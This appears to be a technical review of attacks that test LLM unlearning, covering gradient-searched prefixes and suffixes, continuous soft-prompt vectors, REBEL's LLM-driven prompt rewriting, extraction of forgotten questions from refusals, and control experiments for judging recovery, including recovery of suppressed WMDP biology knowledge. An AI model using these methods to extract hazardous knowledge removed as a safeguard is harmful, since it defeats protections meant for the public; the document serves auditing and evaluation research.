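| Model | No attack | Enhanced GCG | Share of the lost accuracy recovered |
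|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.4% | – | – |
| RMU | 29.9% | 53.9% | 70% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 46.0% | 47% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 49.0% | 58% |

This is strong evidence of suppression, because the search used only six of the 1,273 questions and the prefix can't have supplied the answers to the rest. On the cybersecurity questions, the RMU model's score rose from 27.7% to 35.3%, compared with 42.6% for the base model. This recovery is smaller, but unlearning had also lowered the score less on these questions.

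An attacker would still have got less practical help than the 53.9% suggests. The score depends on which answer letter the model ranks highest, and the prefixes that restored the most accuracy did not always restore the ability to write sensible text. Other prefixes let the RMU model hold a conversation again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. Accuracy also depended on formatting. One prefix reached 51.4% with the model's usual chat format and only 31.2% without it.

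The attack needs the unlearned model's weights, and Łucki and colleagues also used the original model for comparison. Anyone who downloads an unlearned open-weight model may well have both, since developers often publish the original too. Users of a chat service can't run this search, but a prefix someone else found could work for them if the service runs the same model.

### Suffixes found without the unlearned model

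An attacker might also develop a prompt on the base model and try it on an unlearned model whose weights are secret. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* tests this with the Dynamic Unlearning Attack, whose objective is nearly the same as plain GCG's. The targets were ten copies of Llama-3-8B, each trained with NPO to forget a different famous person from RWKU. NPO doesn't fill the activations with noise, so plain gradient search can work on models trained with it.

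The experiment varied what the attacker knew. In the easiest setting, the search could use the test questions. In the next, it could use only other questions about the same person, written by GPT-4. In the hardest, it used questions about five other people, whom other models had unlearned. For each setting, the researchers ran the search once on the unlearned model and once on the base model.

Suffixes found on the base model worked almost as well as suffixes found on the unlearned model. When the attacker knew the person but not the test questions, the base-model suffixes worked slightly better. Keeping the unlearned weights private therefore gives little protection against this attack if the base model is public. All the attacks became weaker as the attacker knew less, though they still beat a fixed set of attack questions written by GPT-4.

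The attack's main result is an average ROUGE-L recall score, which the paper wrongly describes as recovering unlearned knowledge "in 54% of the questions" without access to the unlearned model. The abstract puts the figure at 55.2%. A score of 54 doesn't mean that the models answered 54% of the questions. The largest gain over no attack in any setting was 15.25 points, so the models must have scored at least about 38 without an attack. In the main results, NPO lowered the score on questions about the forgotten person from 76.9 to 40.3. If the two sets of questions are comparable, the best attack regained about two-fifths of that loss.

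Part of that gain could also come from the suffix itself. In the easiest setting, the search selects suffixes that make the known answers more likely, even if they do so by hinting at them. In the hardest setting, the suffixes are optimised on other people and can't contain hints about the person in the test, so the smaller gains there are better evidence that the models still held the knowledge.

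### Searching over continuous vectors

A model converts each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers, before processing it. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can insert any vector at this point, including vectors that correspond to no token. The search can then use gradient descent directly instead of jumping between discrete tokens.

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, applied this to unlearned models. They appended one or more adversarial vectors $e_{\text{adv}}$ to the embedded question $e$ and updated them all at once:

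$$e_{\text{adv}}\leftarrow e_{\text{adv}}-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla\mathcal{L}(F(e\,\|\,e_{\text{adv}}),y)\big)$$

Here $F$ is the model, $\|$ joins the two sequences, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The update uses only the sign of the gradient, so every coordinate moves by the same amount. In tests on harmful requests, the vectors triggered a compliant opening after nine steps on average, about four orders of magnitude faster than comparable searches over tokens.

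The target $y$ in the unlearning tests never contained the answer. On TOFU it was always "Sure, the answer is", and for questions about Harry Potter, GPT-4 wrote similar openings. The search therefore favoured prompts that made the model start to answer, and any answer that followed had to come from the model. This is a much cleaner design than optimising for the answer directly.

On 55 questions about Harry Potter, Llama-2-7B got 34.5% right and the "Who's Harry Potter" model, which had unlearned the books, got 3.6%. The best attack raised this to 30.9%. A single vector trained on all the questions did better than separate vectors for each question, and adding more vectors made the results worse. Schwinn and colleagues attribute both findings to overfitting, in which the vectors learn to produce the target opening and nothing else. When they trained on a quarter of the questions and tested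 on the rest, the attack still reached 28.6%.

These results do not show that the attack recovered nearly everything, because the attack had more tries than the base model. A question counted as answered if the right keyword appeared in any output collected during the attack, including some decoded from the model's intermediate layers, whereas the base model had one try per question. Drawing 100 ordinary samples from the unlearned model, with no attack, reached 27.8%, so most of the recovered answers may have been available through repeated sampling alone. Combining the attack with sampling gave 38.2%, which exceeds the base model's score and shows how much repeated tries inflate the comparison.

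The TOFU results are weaker. Models unlearned with gradient ascent and gradient difference had ROUGE-1 scores of 0.28 and 0.26 on questions about two invented authors, and the attacks raised these to between 0.49 and 0.54. But a model never trained on these authors scores about 0.36 on a similar ROUGE measure from one reply, and would presumably score higher if it were also scored on the best of many replies.

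### Training against the search

*Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* pairs its attack with a defence, latent adversarial unlearning, which also relies on continuous vectors. Ideally, the defence would unlearn the answer under every possible adversarial prompt, but nobody can list them all, and finding even one by token search is slow. A prompt affects later layers only through the activations it produces in earlier ones, so the defence adds a small vector $\delta$ to the activations at an early layer to represent the effect of an adversarial prompt.

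For gradient ascent, the forget loss becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\kappa}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x;\delta)\Big]$$

The inner step searches for the $\delta$, no longer than $\kappa$, that makes the forgotten answer most likely. The outer step changes the weights to make the answer unlikely even with that $\delta$ added. In the main experiments, the researchers added $\delta$ at layer 4 and ran six inner steps for each batch. They call the method AdvGA and the version based on NPO AdvNPO.

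The table gives ROUGE-L scores on RWKU for Llama-3-8B. The methods in the last two rows add a retain term that keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the base model's.

| Method | Forgotten person (lower is better) | Neighbouring knowledge (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 |
| AdvGA | 57.2 | 74.0 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 |
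| AdvNPO | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| NPO with retain term | 45.4 | 77.6 |
| AdvNPO with retain term | 19.5 | 69.4 |

AdvNPO causes far more forgetting than NPO, but it also lowers the score for neighbouring knowledge by about 12 more points, or 8 with the retain term. AdvGA seriously damaged Llama-3.1-8B. The model's score for neighbouring knowledge was 24.3, compared with 72.0 for the base model, and its factuality score fell from 61.2 to 28.8. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the defence has almost no impact on general capabilities.

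Under the Dynamic Unlearning Attack, NPO models gained nearly twice as many points as AdvNPO models did, and suffixes found on the base model hardly helped against AdvNPO. This is encouraging, but AdvNPO was designed to resist this attack. RMU also resisted the standard search until Łucki and colleagues wrote a version adapted to RMU's mechanism. Nobody in this experiment tried a search adapted to AdvNPO.

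The vector's benefit depended heavily on where the researchers added it. It was largest in early layers and faded in deeper ones. Adding the vector directly to the embeddings did not help, which they attribute to it changing the whole prompt, whereas a real attacker only adds a suffix. Even a random vector with no inner search improved on plain NPO, so some of the benefit may come from training with noise rather than from anticipating an attacker.

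### Letting a second model rewrite the prompt

All of the searches above need access to some model's weights. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) uses only the unlearned model's outputs. Its evolutionary search keeps a population of prompts, scores them, and creates new ones from the best.

Each search starts with the plain question. If that fails, one copy of Qwen2.5-7B writes variants, which the program sends to the unlearned model. On TOFU, another copy judges each reply against the correct answer and returns a score from 0 to 1 and a separate verdict on whether the answer leaked. Partial leaks get intermediate scores, so the search can improve a prompt that has only partly worked.

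The prompt-writer's instructions depend on the score of the prompt it is rewriting. If the score is below about 0.3, the prompt-writer should drop the approach and try something quite different, such as a fictional story. If the score is between 0.3 and 0.8, it should keep the idea and make it more persuasive. Above 0.8, it should only polish the wording.

The first round of the search produces 1,500 variants of the plain question. The best 20 get 80 variants each, the best 12 of those get 50 each, the best 8 get 40 each, and the best 5 get 40 each. The search stops as soon as one prompt succeeds, so it tries at most 1,500 + 1,600 + 600 + 320 + 200 = 4,220 prompts per question.

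The attack needs no judge on WMDP, because the program uses the probability of the correct answer letter as the score. It counts the attack as successful when that letter is the most probable of the four. This version of the attack therefore requires access to the model's probabilities for the answer letters, in addition to its text output.

Rybak and colleagues attacked a small Llama model with 400 TOFU questions about 20 authors, and Llama-3-8B with 100 of WMDP's biology questions. The table gives attack success rates as percentages, with repeated sampling (leak@k with $k=1{,}000$) for comparison. IdkNLL trains the model to answer "I don't know", IdkDPO teaches the same answer through preference training, and UNDIAL trains the model to imitate a copy of itself in which the answers to be forgotten are less likely.

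| Method | TOFU, plain | TOFU, 1,000 samples | TOFU, REBEL | WMDP, plain | WMDP, 1,000 samples | WMDP, REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.00 | 45.25 | 60.00 | 22 | 26 | 33 |
| NPO | 4.75 | 18.75 | 36.25 | 25 | 44 | 60 |
| AltPO | 1.50 | 13.25 | 30.00 | – | – | – |
| IdkDPO | 0.00 | 4.75 | 22.00 | 28 | 58 | 69 |
| IdkNLL | 0.50 | 3.25 | 22.00 | 32 | 66 | 93 |
| RMU | 0.25 | 1.75 | 16.50 | – | – | – |
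| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 1.75 | 8.25 | 21 | 24 | 31 |
| UNDIAL | – | – | – | 26 | 51 | 85 |

SimNPO is much easier to attack than NPO on TOFU (60% against 36.25%) but much harder on WMDP (33% against 60%). Ordinary tests did not reveal either gap. On WMDP the two methods had almost the same accuracy, and on TOFU SimNPO appeared to forget more effectively on all three standard measures that Rybak and colleagues used.

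A developer therefore can't assume that the method that held up best on invented authors will do so on hazardous knowledge. The reason for the reversal is unclear, because the two tests also differ in model size, question format and scoring rule.

### What REBEL's success rate measures

Rybak and colleagues give the prompt-writing model the hidden answer. A real attacker who had the answer would not need the attack, so REBEL is better understood as a tool for developers auditing a model. The audit is still useful if the prompt-writing model uses the answer only to guide its search. But that model can also put the answer, or a strong hint, into the prompt, and then the unlearned model only has to repeat the answer or infer it from the hint.

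The instructions for TOFU forbid putting the answer in the prompt, but the prompt-writer sometimes does it anyway. In the paper's example of a complete search, the question is where the fictional geologist Hina Ameen grew up, and the answer is Karachi. The first rewritten prompt mentions her "upbringing in Karachi", and the prompt that counts as a success also mentions Karachi. The search was unnecessary, because the model had already named Karachi in reply to the original question, but the judge wrongly scored that reply 0.20.

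Other successes are more convincing. The IdkNLL model gave no answer when asked which genre the invented author Behrouz Rohani writes in. Given a rewritten prompt about which "universe" his work enchants, it correctly named Star Wars. The word "universe" narrows the possible answers, but a model with no information about him could have named many others. An example for gradient difference is less convincing, because the model placed Rajeev Majumdar's novels in South Asia, which could be guessed from his name.

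The sampling results help separate these possibilities, because sampling 1,000 times doesn't involve rewriting the prompt. For SimNPO on TOFU, sampling alone reached 45.25%, so hints in the prompts can account for at most the remaining 15 points. For RMU, sampling reached only 1.75% and REBEL reached 16.5%, so nearly all of REBEL's result depends on rewritten prompts that may contain hints. REBEL also had up to four times as many tries as sampling.

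The WMDP figures are much harder to interpret because the prompt-writer is instructed to "add distinct keywords unique to the correct answer" in close cases, and to argue against a wrong option when the model prefers it. A model with no knowledge of biology could then pick the right letter by matching words in the question to words in the options. In one of the published successes, the rewritten question contains technical detail that the original lacked.

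Selection adds to the problem, because the search stops at the first prompt that makes the model rank the correct letter first. If rewriting a question merely shuffled the model's preferences among the four letters, some of 4,220 rewrites would very probably succeed by luck, and only someone who already knew the answer could tell which ones. So REBEL's 93% for IdkNLL is not comparable to an exam score of 93%, or to the 53.9% that Łucki and colleagues obtained with one prefix for all the questions.

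Rybak and colleagues argue that the judge's errors mostly make the success rates too low, because it is strict and misses subtle leaks. They may be right about the judge, but some successes could still come from hints or luck. Running the same search on a model that had never learned the facts would show how many do, but they report no such run.

### Recovering the questions instead of the answers

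All these attackers already know which question to ask. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, instead try to find out what a model was made to forget. Their attack uses only the text the model generates.

With several unlearning methods, the model refuses questions about the forgotten material but answers similar questions normally, which reveals what was unlearned. One example is a clinical assistant that has unlearned the link between a patient and HIV treatment. If it answers questions about the patient's other care but refuses one about HIV treatment, an attacker can infer the link without seeing the answer.

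The attack, Targeted Active Search, requires a collection of retained questions, which the model was not meant to forget. The program extracts the names from these questions and turns the questions into templates, such as "Where was ___ born?", so that any name can go into any template. It scores each reply by whether the reply contains a typical refusal phrase or resembles a known refusal in meaning.

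Trying every combination takes many queries, so the search uses earlier results to choose each new query. It keeps a probability distribution for how likely each name is to be the forgotten one, and another for how informative each template is. At each step it uses a method called Thompson sampling, which draws a random value from every distribution and queries the name and template with the highest draws. A refusal raises the estimate for the name and an ordinary answer lowers it, while a template that provokes refusals for every name is rated less informative. Thompson sampling concentrates queries on the most likely candidates but still gives uncertain ones a chance.

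The program uses at most a fifth of the budget on an initial sweep and reserves a tenth for a final round that gives the leading candidates equal numbers of queries. It then puts the identified name into all the templates and keeps the questions that the model refuses.

Au and colleagues tested DPO, NPO and LUNAR on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Besides TOFU, they used DUSK, where the forget and retain sets share some knowledge, and PISTOL, whose questions concern a relation between two named parties. They hid a randomly chosen name in each dataset, or a pair of names in PISTOL, and the attack identified it in every run. Recall is the share of forgotten questions that the attack reconstructed, and precision is the share of reconstructed questions that were in the forget set. A judge model counted a reconstructed question as a match if it had the same topic as a forgotten one,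 whatever the wording.

| Dataset | All combinations | Queries allowed | Queries with early stopping | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK | 1,278 | 500 | 285 | 86.1% | 68.0% |
| PISTOL | 18,216 | 1,000 | 868 | 95.4% | 65.8% |
| TOFU | 804,138 | 5,000 | 2,488 | 87.3% | 57.6% |

The attacker reconstructs most of the forgotten questions but also produces many false positives. On TOFU, about two in five of the reconstructed questions were never in the forget set.

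Most of the claimed 99.7% reduction in queries on TOFU comes from removing duplicate templates. The 804,138 combinations come from 223 names and 3,606 templates, most of which are different wordings of the same few questions. Au and colleagues merged the templates into 74 and kept the 30 with short factual answers. Trying all 223 names in those 30 templates would take only 6,690 queries. The adaptive search also helps. Without the merged templates and with the same 5,000 queries, it still found the right name 87.5% of the time, compared with 18.5% for random querying.

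On PISTOL, trying every combination found the right pair in 88.9% of runs, which was worse than the adaptive search. A model that has unlearned a fact about two parties often also refuses questions about one of them and somebody else. As a result, several pairs look equally suspicious, and it takes repeated queries to tell them apart.

Of the unlearning methods, LUNAR produced the most narrowly targeted refusals, with an average precision of 79.9% and recall of 78.0%. DPO and NPO models refused more widely, so the attacker recovered more of the forget set (96.6% and 94.3%) but also got more false alarms. Suppressing the answers more thoroughly did not stop the attack from recovering the questions. On PISTOL, the NPO models' replies shared no words with the forgotten answers, but the attack still reconstructed 96.1% of the questions.

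The attack doesn't show whether the answers remain in the weights. Even if a fact has been completely erased from a model, the model's refusals could reveal that someone asked for the fact's removal. That would still be a failure by the usual standard, because a retrained model wouldn't be expected to respond to those questions differently from others it couldn't answer.

The main limit on the attack is that the forgotten name has to appear in the retained questions. This is realistic for a patient with some public and some private information, but less so when a developer removes a person entirely, although an attacker could try a list of names from elsewhere. The attack was also less reliable when the model had forgotten two people. It always ranked both at the top, but it didn't always return exactly two names. For one pair of TOFU authors, it did so in only four of nine runs.

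Au and colleagues doubt that varying the wording of refusals would help much, since the search also compares the meanings of replies and combines many of them. Refusing more broadly would hide the target a little better but make the model less useful. They would want a model whose replies don't let an outsider tell forgotten topics from ordinary ones, but they leave building one to future work.

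## Control experiments: does a prompt recover knowledge or supply it?

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that many tests, not just a few careless ones, add information to an unlearned model and then count it as knowledge the model had kept. They also find that results change with the form of the answer, and that a model can infer some "forgotten" facts from facts it was allowed to keep. They conclude that existing tests can make unlearning look better or worse than it is, not that unlearning works.

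Łucki and colleagues' main example of a prompt attack is enhanced GCG, which they used to raise an RMU model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 29.9% to 53.9% with a single prefix.

### How many answers fit in a prefix

The prefix had about 100 tokens, from a vocabulary of about 32,000. Choosing one token conveys at most $\log_2 32{,}000\approx15$ bits, and naming the right option out of four takes 2 bits. Feng and colleagues compare the capacity of the prefix with the size of the answers, rounding to 1,300 questions and 55% accuracy:

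$$100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx1{,}500\text{ bits}\qquad 1{,}300\times\log_2 4\times0.55\approx1{,}430\text{ bits}$$

On this count, the prefix has just enough room for every answer the model got right.

The second figure is too high, because guessing already gives 25%. Someone could reach 55% by passing on the answers to 40% of the questions and leaving the model to guess the rest ($0.40+0.60\times0.25=0.55$), at a cost of 0.8 bits per question. Rate-distortion theory, which gives the fewest bits needed to describe data with a given share of errors, puts the minimum lower still. For four equally likely answers and an error rate $D$, it is

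$$R(D)=\log_2 4-H(D)-D\log_2 3,\qquad H(D)=-D\log_2 D-(1-D)\log_2(1-D)$$

With $D=0.45$, this comes to $2-0.993-0.713\approx0.29$ bits per question, or about 380 bits in all, which about 26 tokens could hold. The prefix has roughly four times the capacity it needs, so on capacity alone, the objection is stronger than Feng and colleagues made it. But this estimate requires an ideal code and a model that can decode it.

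### Where the answers would have to come from

A prefix long enough to encode the answers doesn't necessarily contain them. Łucki and colleagues ran the search on six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. Any information about the other 1,267 answers would have had to come from elsewhere, possibly from the two models used in the search.

The recovered answers could have come from either of two models used in the prompt search. One was the unlearned model, whose gradients guided the choice of tokens. If the answers came from it, the model still contained them, and the conclusion that unlearning had only suppressed the knowledge stands. The other was the original Zephyr-7B, which can answer many of the questions. The search used the first 10 tokens of Zephyr's reply as the target output for the unlearned model, and the next 25 to compare the two models' activations.

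Zephyr could therefore have supplied outside information, but the search used only its behaviour on six prompts, which seems unlikely to convey hundreds of unrelated answers. Choosing the best of many finished prefixes by test score would add little, since picking one out of 1,000 conveys at most 10 bits. The direct check would be to run the same search, with Zephyr as the reference, on a model that never learned the biology. If that model's accuracy stayed near 25%, the prefix would not be supplying the answers.

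### A prefix from a model that had memorised the test

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology questions until it overfitted to them, then used seven of the questions to search for a prefix on this model. When they put the prefix before all the questions and gave them to the original Llama model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that an optimised prompt can inject knowledge of the forget set.

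The prefix may instead raise the score by helping the model handle multiple-choice questions, without carrying any answers. A model with one billion parameters may contain more knowledge of biology than its answers in that format show. Searching for a prefix on a copy that had not memorised the test would help distinguish the two explanations. So would letting the copy memorise only half the questions and checking whether the gain was confined to that half.

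Under either explanation, the 14-point gain from a prefix undermines the usual comparison, because this Llama model had unlearned nothing. Łucki and colleagues compare the RMU model with a prefix (53.9%) to Zephyr without one (64.4%), and don't report a score for Zephyr with a prefix. If a prefix would also help Zephyr, then part of the RMU model's 24-point gain came from the prefix helping with the test in general, and the attack recovered less of the lost knowledge than it appears to have.

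### Vectors that can force any text

Attacks that insert continuous vectors can carry far more information than attacks that use tokens. A single input vector for Llama-2-7B has 4,096 coordinates, which is 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks and included a control that most of the other experiments lack, a model that had never seen the facts.

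In one experiment, trainable vectors were added to each TOFU question and adjusted until the model produced the target answer. If 3,000 steps were not enough, the number of vectors was doubled, up to 16. The table gives the average number of vectors needed.

| Model | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned, range over seven methods | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

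The differences are tiny compared with the variation between questions, and none is statistically significant. With 10,000 steps, one or two vectors were enough for every answer. Chen and colleagues then removed the question and set strings of random characters as the target. One vector could force 150 characters, and ten could force more than 400. They drew the characters from a set of 94, so 150 of them carry about 980 bits, all of which must have come from the vector.

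An attack that trains vectors towards the answer therefore can't distinguish a model that kept a fact from one that never had it. Chen and colleagues extend this conclusion to soft-token attacks in general, including the one by Schwinn and colleagues. This goes too far, because Schwinn and colleagues trained theirs only towards an affirmative opening of the response.

*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) also used an attack that forced the model only to begin its answer affirmatively, and tested it on both the base model and the unlearned one. The attack drew out 57% of the Harry Potter answers from the original Llama-2 and 50% from the version that had unlearned the books. The comparison is fair because both models got the same kind of help, and the small gap suggests that unlearning removed little.

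### Counting the tokens that go in and come out

Schwarzschild and colleagues also propose a test that limits how much a prompt can supply. Let $y$ be a text and $x^*$ the shortest prompt that makes model $M$ produce exactly that text under greedy decoding. The *adversarial compression ratio* is

$$\text{ACR}(M,y)=\frac{|y|}{|x^*|},\qquad x^*=\arg\min_x|x|\ \text{ such that }\ M(x)=y$$

where the bars count tokens. If five tokens bring out a 20-token sentence, the ratio is 4. Schwarzschild and colleagues count a training text as memorised when its ratio is above 1, on the reasoning that fewer tokens went in than came out, so the weights must have supplied the rest. A prompt that quotes the sentence and asks the model to repeat it doesn't pass, because it is longer than its output.

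This reasoning is incomplete because ordinary prose is predictable, so a sentence carries far fewer than 15 bits per token. If a model needs 3 bits per token to encode a 20-token news sentence, the sentence takes 60 bits. Four prompt tokens at 15 bits each can encode that much, even if the model has never seen the sentence.

Schwarzschild and colleagues searched for prompts that would make several Pythia models output 100 random strings, as well as sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models' training. They never found a prompt shorter than its target. For famous quotations, they found shorter prompts for almost half the set on Pythia-1.4B. They also allow for stricter thresholds, such as the ratio that an ordinary compression program achieves on the same text.

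A high ratio is much more informative than a low one. Nobody can try every prompt, so the method starts with five random tokens and optimises them with GCG, removing a token after each success and adding five after each failure. The shortest prompt it finds may not be the shortest that exists, so the true ratio is at least as high as the measured one. A low ratio might only mean that the search missed a shorter prompt, or that the model knows the fact but not that exact sentence. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend treating a memorised text as proof that unlearning failed, and an unmemorised one as inconclusive. One exception is a long output that the model can produce from a short instruction, such as "count from 1 to 1000", without having memorised it.

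On TOFU, Schwarzschild and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 unlearn 5% of the question-answer pairs. After 16 steps the model could no longer complete any of these answers exactly, but the search could still compress a considerable share of them. Some of this compression may not come from memory, because TOFU's answers repeat much of the wording of the questions. A model trained only on the pairs about other authors might also compress a few of these answers.

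### Letters, option texts and free answers

There are at least two reasonable ways to read off a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The tester can show the model all four options and take the most probable letter, or leave the options out and take the option text $a$ with the highest average log-probability per token:

$$\arg\max_{\ell\in\{A,B,C,D\}}\pi_\theta(\ell\mid q,a_1,\dots,a_4)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\arg\max_{a\in\{a_1,\dots,a_4\}}\frac{1}{|a|}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid q)$$

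With the enhanced GCG prefix, the RMU model scored 53.9% when graded by answer letter, but Feng and colleagues report only 26.3% when they judged its open-ended answers. They conclude that the attack may raise multiple-choice accuracy without showing that the information is in the model.

That conclusion is premature. The description of the open-ended test doesn't make clear whether the model chose among the four option texts or wrote its own answer. A score of 26.3% is about chance in the first case but well above it in the second. The prefixes with the best letter scores also did not always restore the model's ability to write sensible text, and without that ability a model will fail an open-ended test whatever knowledge it retains. Guessing also doesn't explain a letter score of 53.9% over 1,273 questions. If the prefix didn't contain the answers, either the model had retained them or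 the questions contained clues to some of them. The letter score is better evidence of what remains in the weights, although the open-ended score is a better guide to what a user could get out of the model.

A model's failure to follow the answer format can also hide knowledge. In the rewording tests by Jang and colleagues, only 40% of the RMU model's replies were in the right format, and about 40% of those were correct. The other 60% were scored at chance, 25%, so the average was about 31%, which looks like near-total forgetting. But the questions that got a properly formatted answer may have been those that RMU disrupted least. Jang and colleagues also examined the model's activations and found no meaningful trace of the missing answers.

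Feng and colleagues also saw rankings change with the format. They searched for suffixes that would make Zephyr-7B and its unlearned versions answer WMDP questions correctly, and counted a success when the suffix was short enough. RMU and NPO lowered the success rate slightly when the model only had to rank the right letter above the other three, and a lot when the right answer had to be more probable than anything else in the vocabulary. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU lowered the rate but NPO raised it above the base model's.

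The compression ratios for written answers are more consistent. On the biology questions, the median fell from 2.50 for the base model to 1.58 after NPO and 1.25 after RMU. On the chemistry questions, which neither method had targeted, it was 1.67 for both the base and RMU models and 1.57 for the NPO model. RMU's effect was therefore larger and more limited to biology. A median above 1 is weaker evidence of memorisation here than in the original test, because the question supplies part of the answer but isn't counted in the ratio.

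### Facts a model can work out

Holding some questions out of the search is a useful control only if the other questions don't help answer them. Feng and colleagues tested this on TOFU by writing ten multiple-choice questions about each author in the dataset and fine-tuning Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. The model's accuracy on the remaining questions improved significantly. They infer that TOFU contains spurious correlations, patterns that let a model answer questions about people it has never read about.

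The experiment may be flawed because Feng and colleagues treat every question as being about a different person, when there are ten questions per author. If they split the set by question rather than by author, some held-out questions were about authors who also appeared in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning may also have trained Phi-1.5 to answer with a letter, which would raise its score on any multiple-choice test.

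A later experiment supports the main point without either problem. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) compared the negative log-likelihood of TOFU's official retrained model, which had learned 90% of the data, on authors it had never seen with the figure for new questions and answers from outside TOFU, which no model had learned. A lower figure means that the correct answer is more probable under the model. The figures were between about 0.5 and 2 nats for the unseen authors and about 8 for the new questions and answers. A model evidently learns a lot from the retained authors about how the missing answers will be worded. Yang and Yeung describe these facts as inferable from style, so the gap doesn't mean that the model can state an unseen author's birthplace.

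*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds a similar effect in fine-tuning attacks that use harmless text. The paper argues that similar sentence structure explains much of why text on a related topic had seemed to researchers to restore unlearned knowledge best. In the Harry Potter test, text with little relevance to the books restored about as much as highly relevant text did, and the two were about equally similar in structure to the forgotten material.

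### What a sound test needs

The most useful control is to run the same attack on a model that never learned the facts. Its score measures how often the attack produces correct answers through answers hidden in the prompt, lucky guesses or patterns shared with the retain set, and the tester doesn't have to know which of these is responsible. Testers should also run the attack on the base model, to avoid mistaking a prompt that improves performance on any test for one that restores knowledge.

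Researchers already use the first control when testing whether a model was trained on particular texts. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (2026) searches for prompts that make protected text easier to detect when developers have rewritten it before training. When neither the text nor a rewritten version had been in the training data, the search found nothing and detection stayed near chance. In unlearning research, the September 2026 survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* lists strings that the model never learned as a required control for recovery attacks. It also recommends reporting the attacker's access and the number of samples.

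Yang and Yeung taught small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, two sets of invented facts and used several methods to make them unlearn one set. Training a model without the facts takes a lot of compute, so they instead compared each unlearned model's predictions on the forgotten facts with its predictions on similar facts it had never seen, using wordings that had appeared in neither training nor unlearning. In this case, the missing control had made unlearning look more effective than it was. Models that looked close to a retrained one on the familiar wordings still assigned higher probability to the forgotten facts than to never-learned ones, by 2.82 nats, a factor of about 17.

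A comparison of this kind needs enough never-learned facts. With $m$ forgotten facts and $n$ never-learned ones, a rank test can't give a p-value below $1/\binom{m+n}{m}$. To test $K$ unlearned models with an overall error rate of $\alpha$, a tester therefore needs

$$\binom{m+n}{m}\ge\frac{K}{\alpha}$$

Testing 20 models at a 5% error rate requires at least 400 ways to divide the facts into forgotten and never-learned groups. Four facts of each kind give only 70, so no model could fail the test, however much it remembered. Yang and Yeung's first design had this flaw and rejected none of 820 unlearned models. With 16 never-learned facts, the number of ways rises to 4,845, and the test rejected 498 models. On TOFU, however, it rejected every model, because the answers are so predictable that even perfect unlearning could not make them look unknown. The only adequate control there is a retrained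 model.

Held-out questions protect against a prompt that contains the answers to the questions used in the search. Feng and colleagues also want testers to declare an information budget for the prompt. The budget can be strict for a prefix shared by all the questions, because fewer than 25 tokens could not carry enough information to raise accuracy on 1,273 questions from blind guessing to 55%. A budget is useless when each question gets its own prompt, as in REBEL, because choosing one of 4,220 rewrites can convey 12 bits and a four-option answer needs only 2. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) instead estimates how much information about the target the unlearned model's internal representations still share with the base model's. This measures what the model kept rather than what a prompt could add.

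Feng and colleagues also recommend reporting leakage separately for each answer format. Even with these controls, a failed recovery does not prove erasure. Yang and Yeung built a model that kept all its knowledge but subtracted 10 from the scores of the supposedly forgotten answers' tokens before each prediction. It passed all their output tests in 12 of 45 cases. They note that detecting it would require access to the model's internals or a relearning test.

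## Tests that change the model's weights or activations

When every prompt tried fails to bring out a fact, either the model no longer holds it or nobody has found the right prompt, and trying more prompts can't settle which. A tester with white-box access can instead change the model directly, by altering its activations, deleting or rounding some of its weights, or training it a little further. Łucki and colleagues point out that all these methods except further training can only recover knowledge that the weights still hold.

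One of their experiments on RMU shows why a failed prompt is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. They suspected that RMU reacts to particular words, so they inserted stray characters into the WMDP biology questions at regular intervals, which hardly changed the score. Then they used the model's activations to find which tokens triggered RMU's noise, and broke up only those. At one setting, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the base model on the same altered questions, so it still had knowledge that the first set of prompts had failed to recover.

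### An answer among B candidates

An early definition of failed deletion comes from Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* An attacker extracts a set $C_i$ of $B$ candidate answers to question $i$, and deletion has failed if the true answer $y_i$ is among them. Over $N$ questions,

$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[y_i\in C_i],\qquad |C_i|=B$$

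They give three reasons for allowing more than one guess. The attacker may be able to check each candidate, as with a password, or act on all of them at once, for instance by harassing someone at several possible email addresses. The "attacker" may also be the person the information is about, who would be unlikely to accept that a model had forgotten their work address if it reliably appeared on a list of 20 guesses.

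Patil and colleagues deleted single facts from GPT-J with model editing, which changes weights to overwrite one association. Their white-box attack used the logit lens. A language model builds up its next token layer by layer, and the logit lens applies the model's output matrix $W$ to the activation at an intermediate layer $l$, as if that layer were the last:

$$p^{(l)}=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W\,h^{(l)}(x)\big)$$

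With $B=20$, the deleted answer was among the candidates 38% of the time. A black-box attack that sampled answers to automatically generated paraphrases succeeded 29% of the time. Extending the edit to the intermediate layers cut the white-box rate to 2.4%, but this defence did worse against attacks it wasn't designed for.
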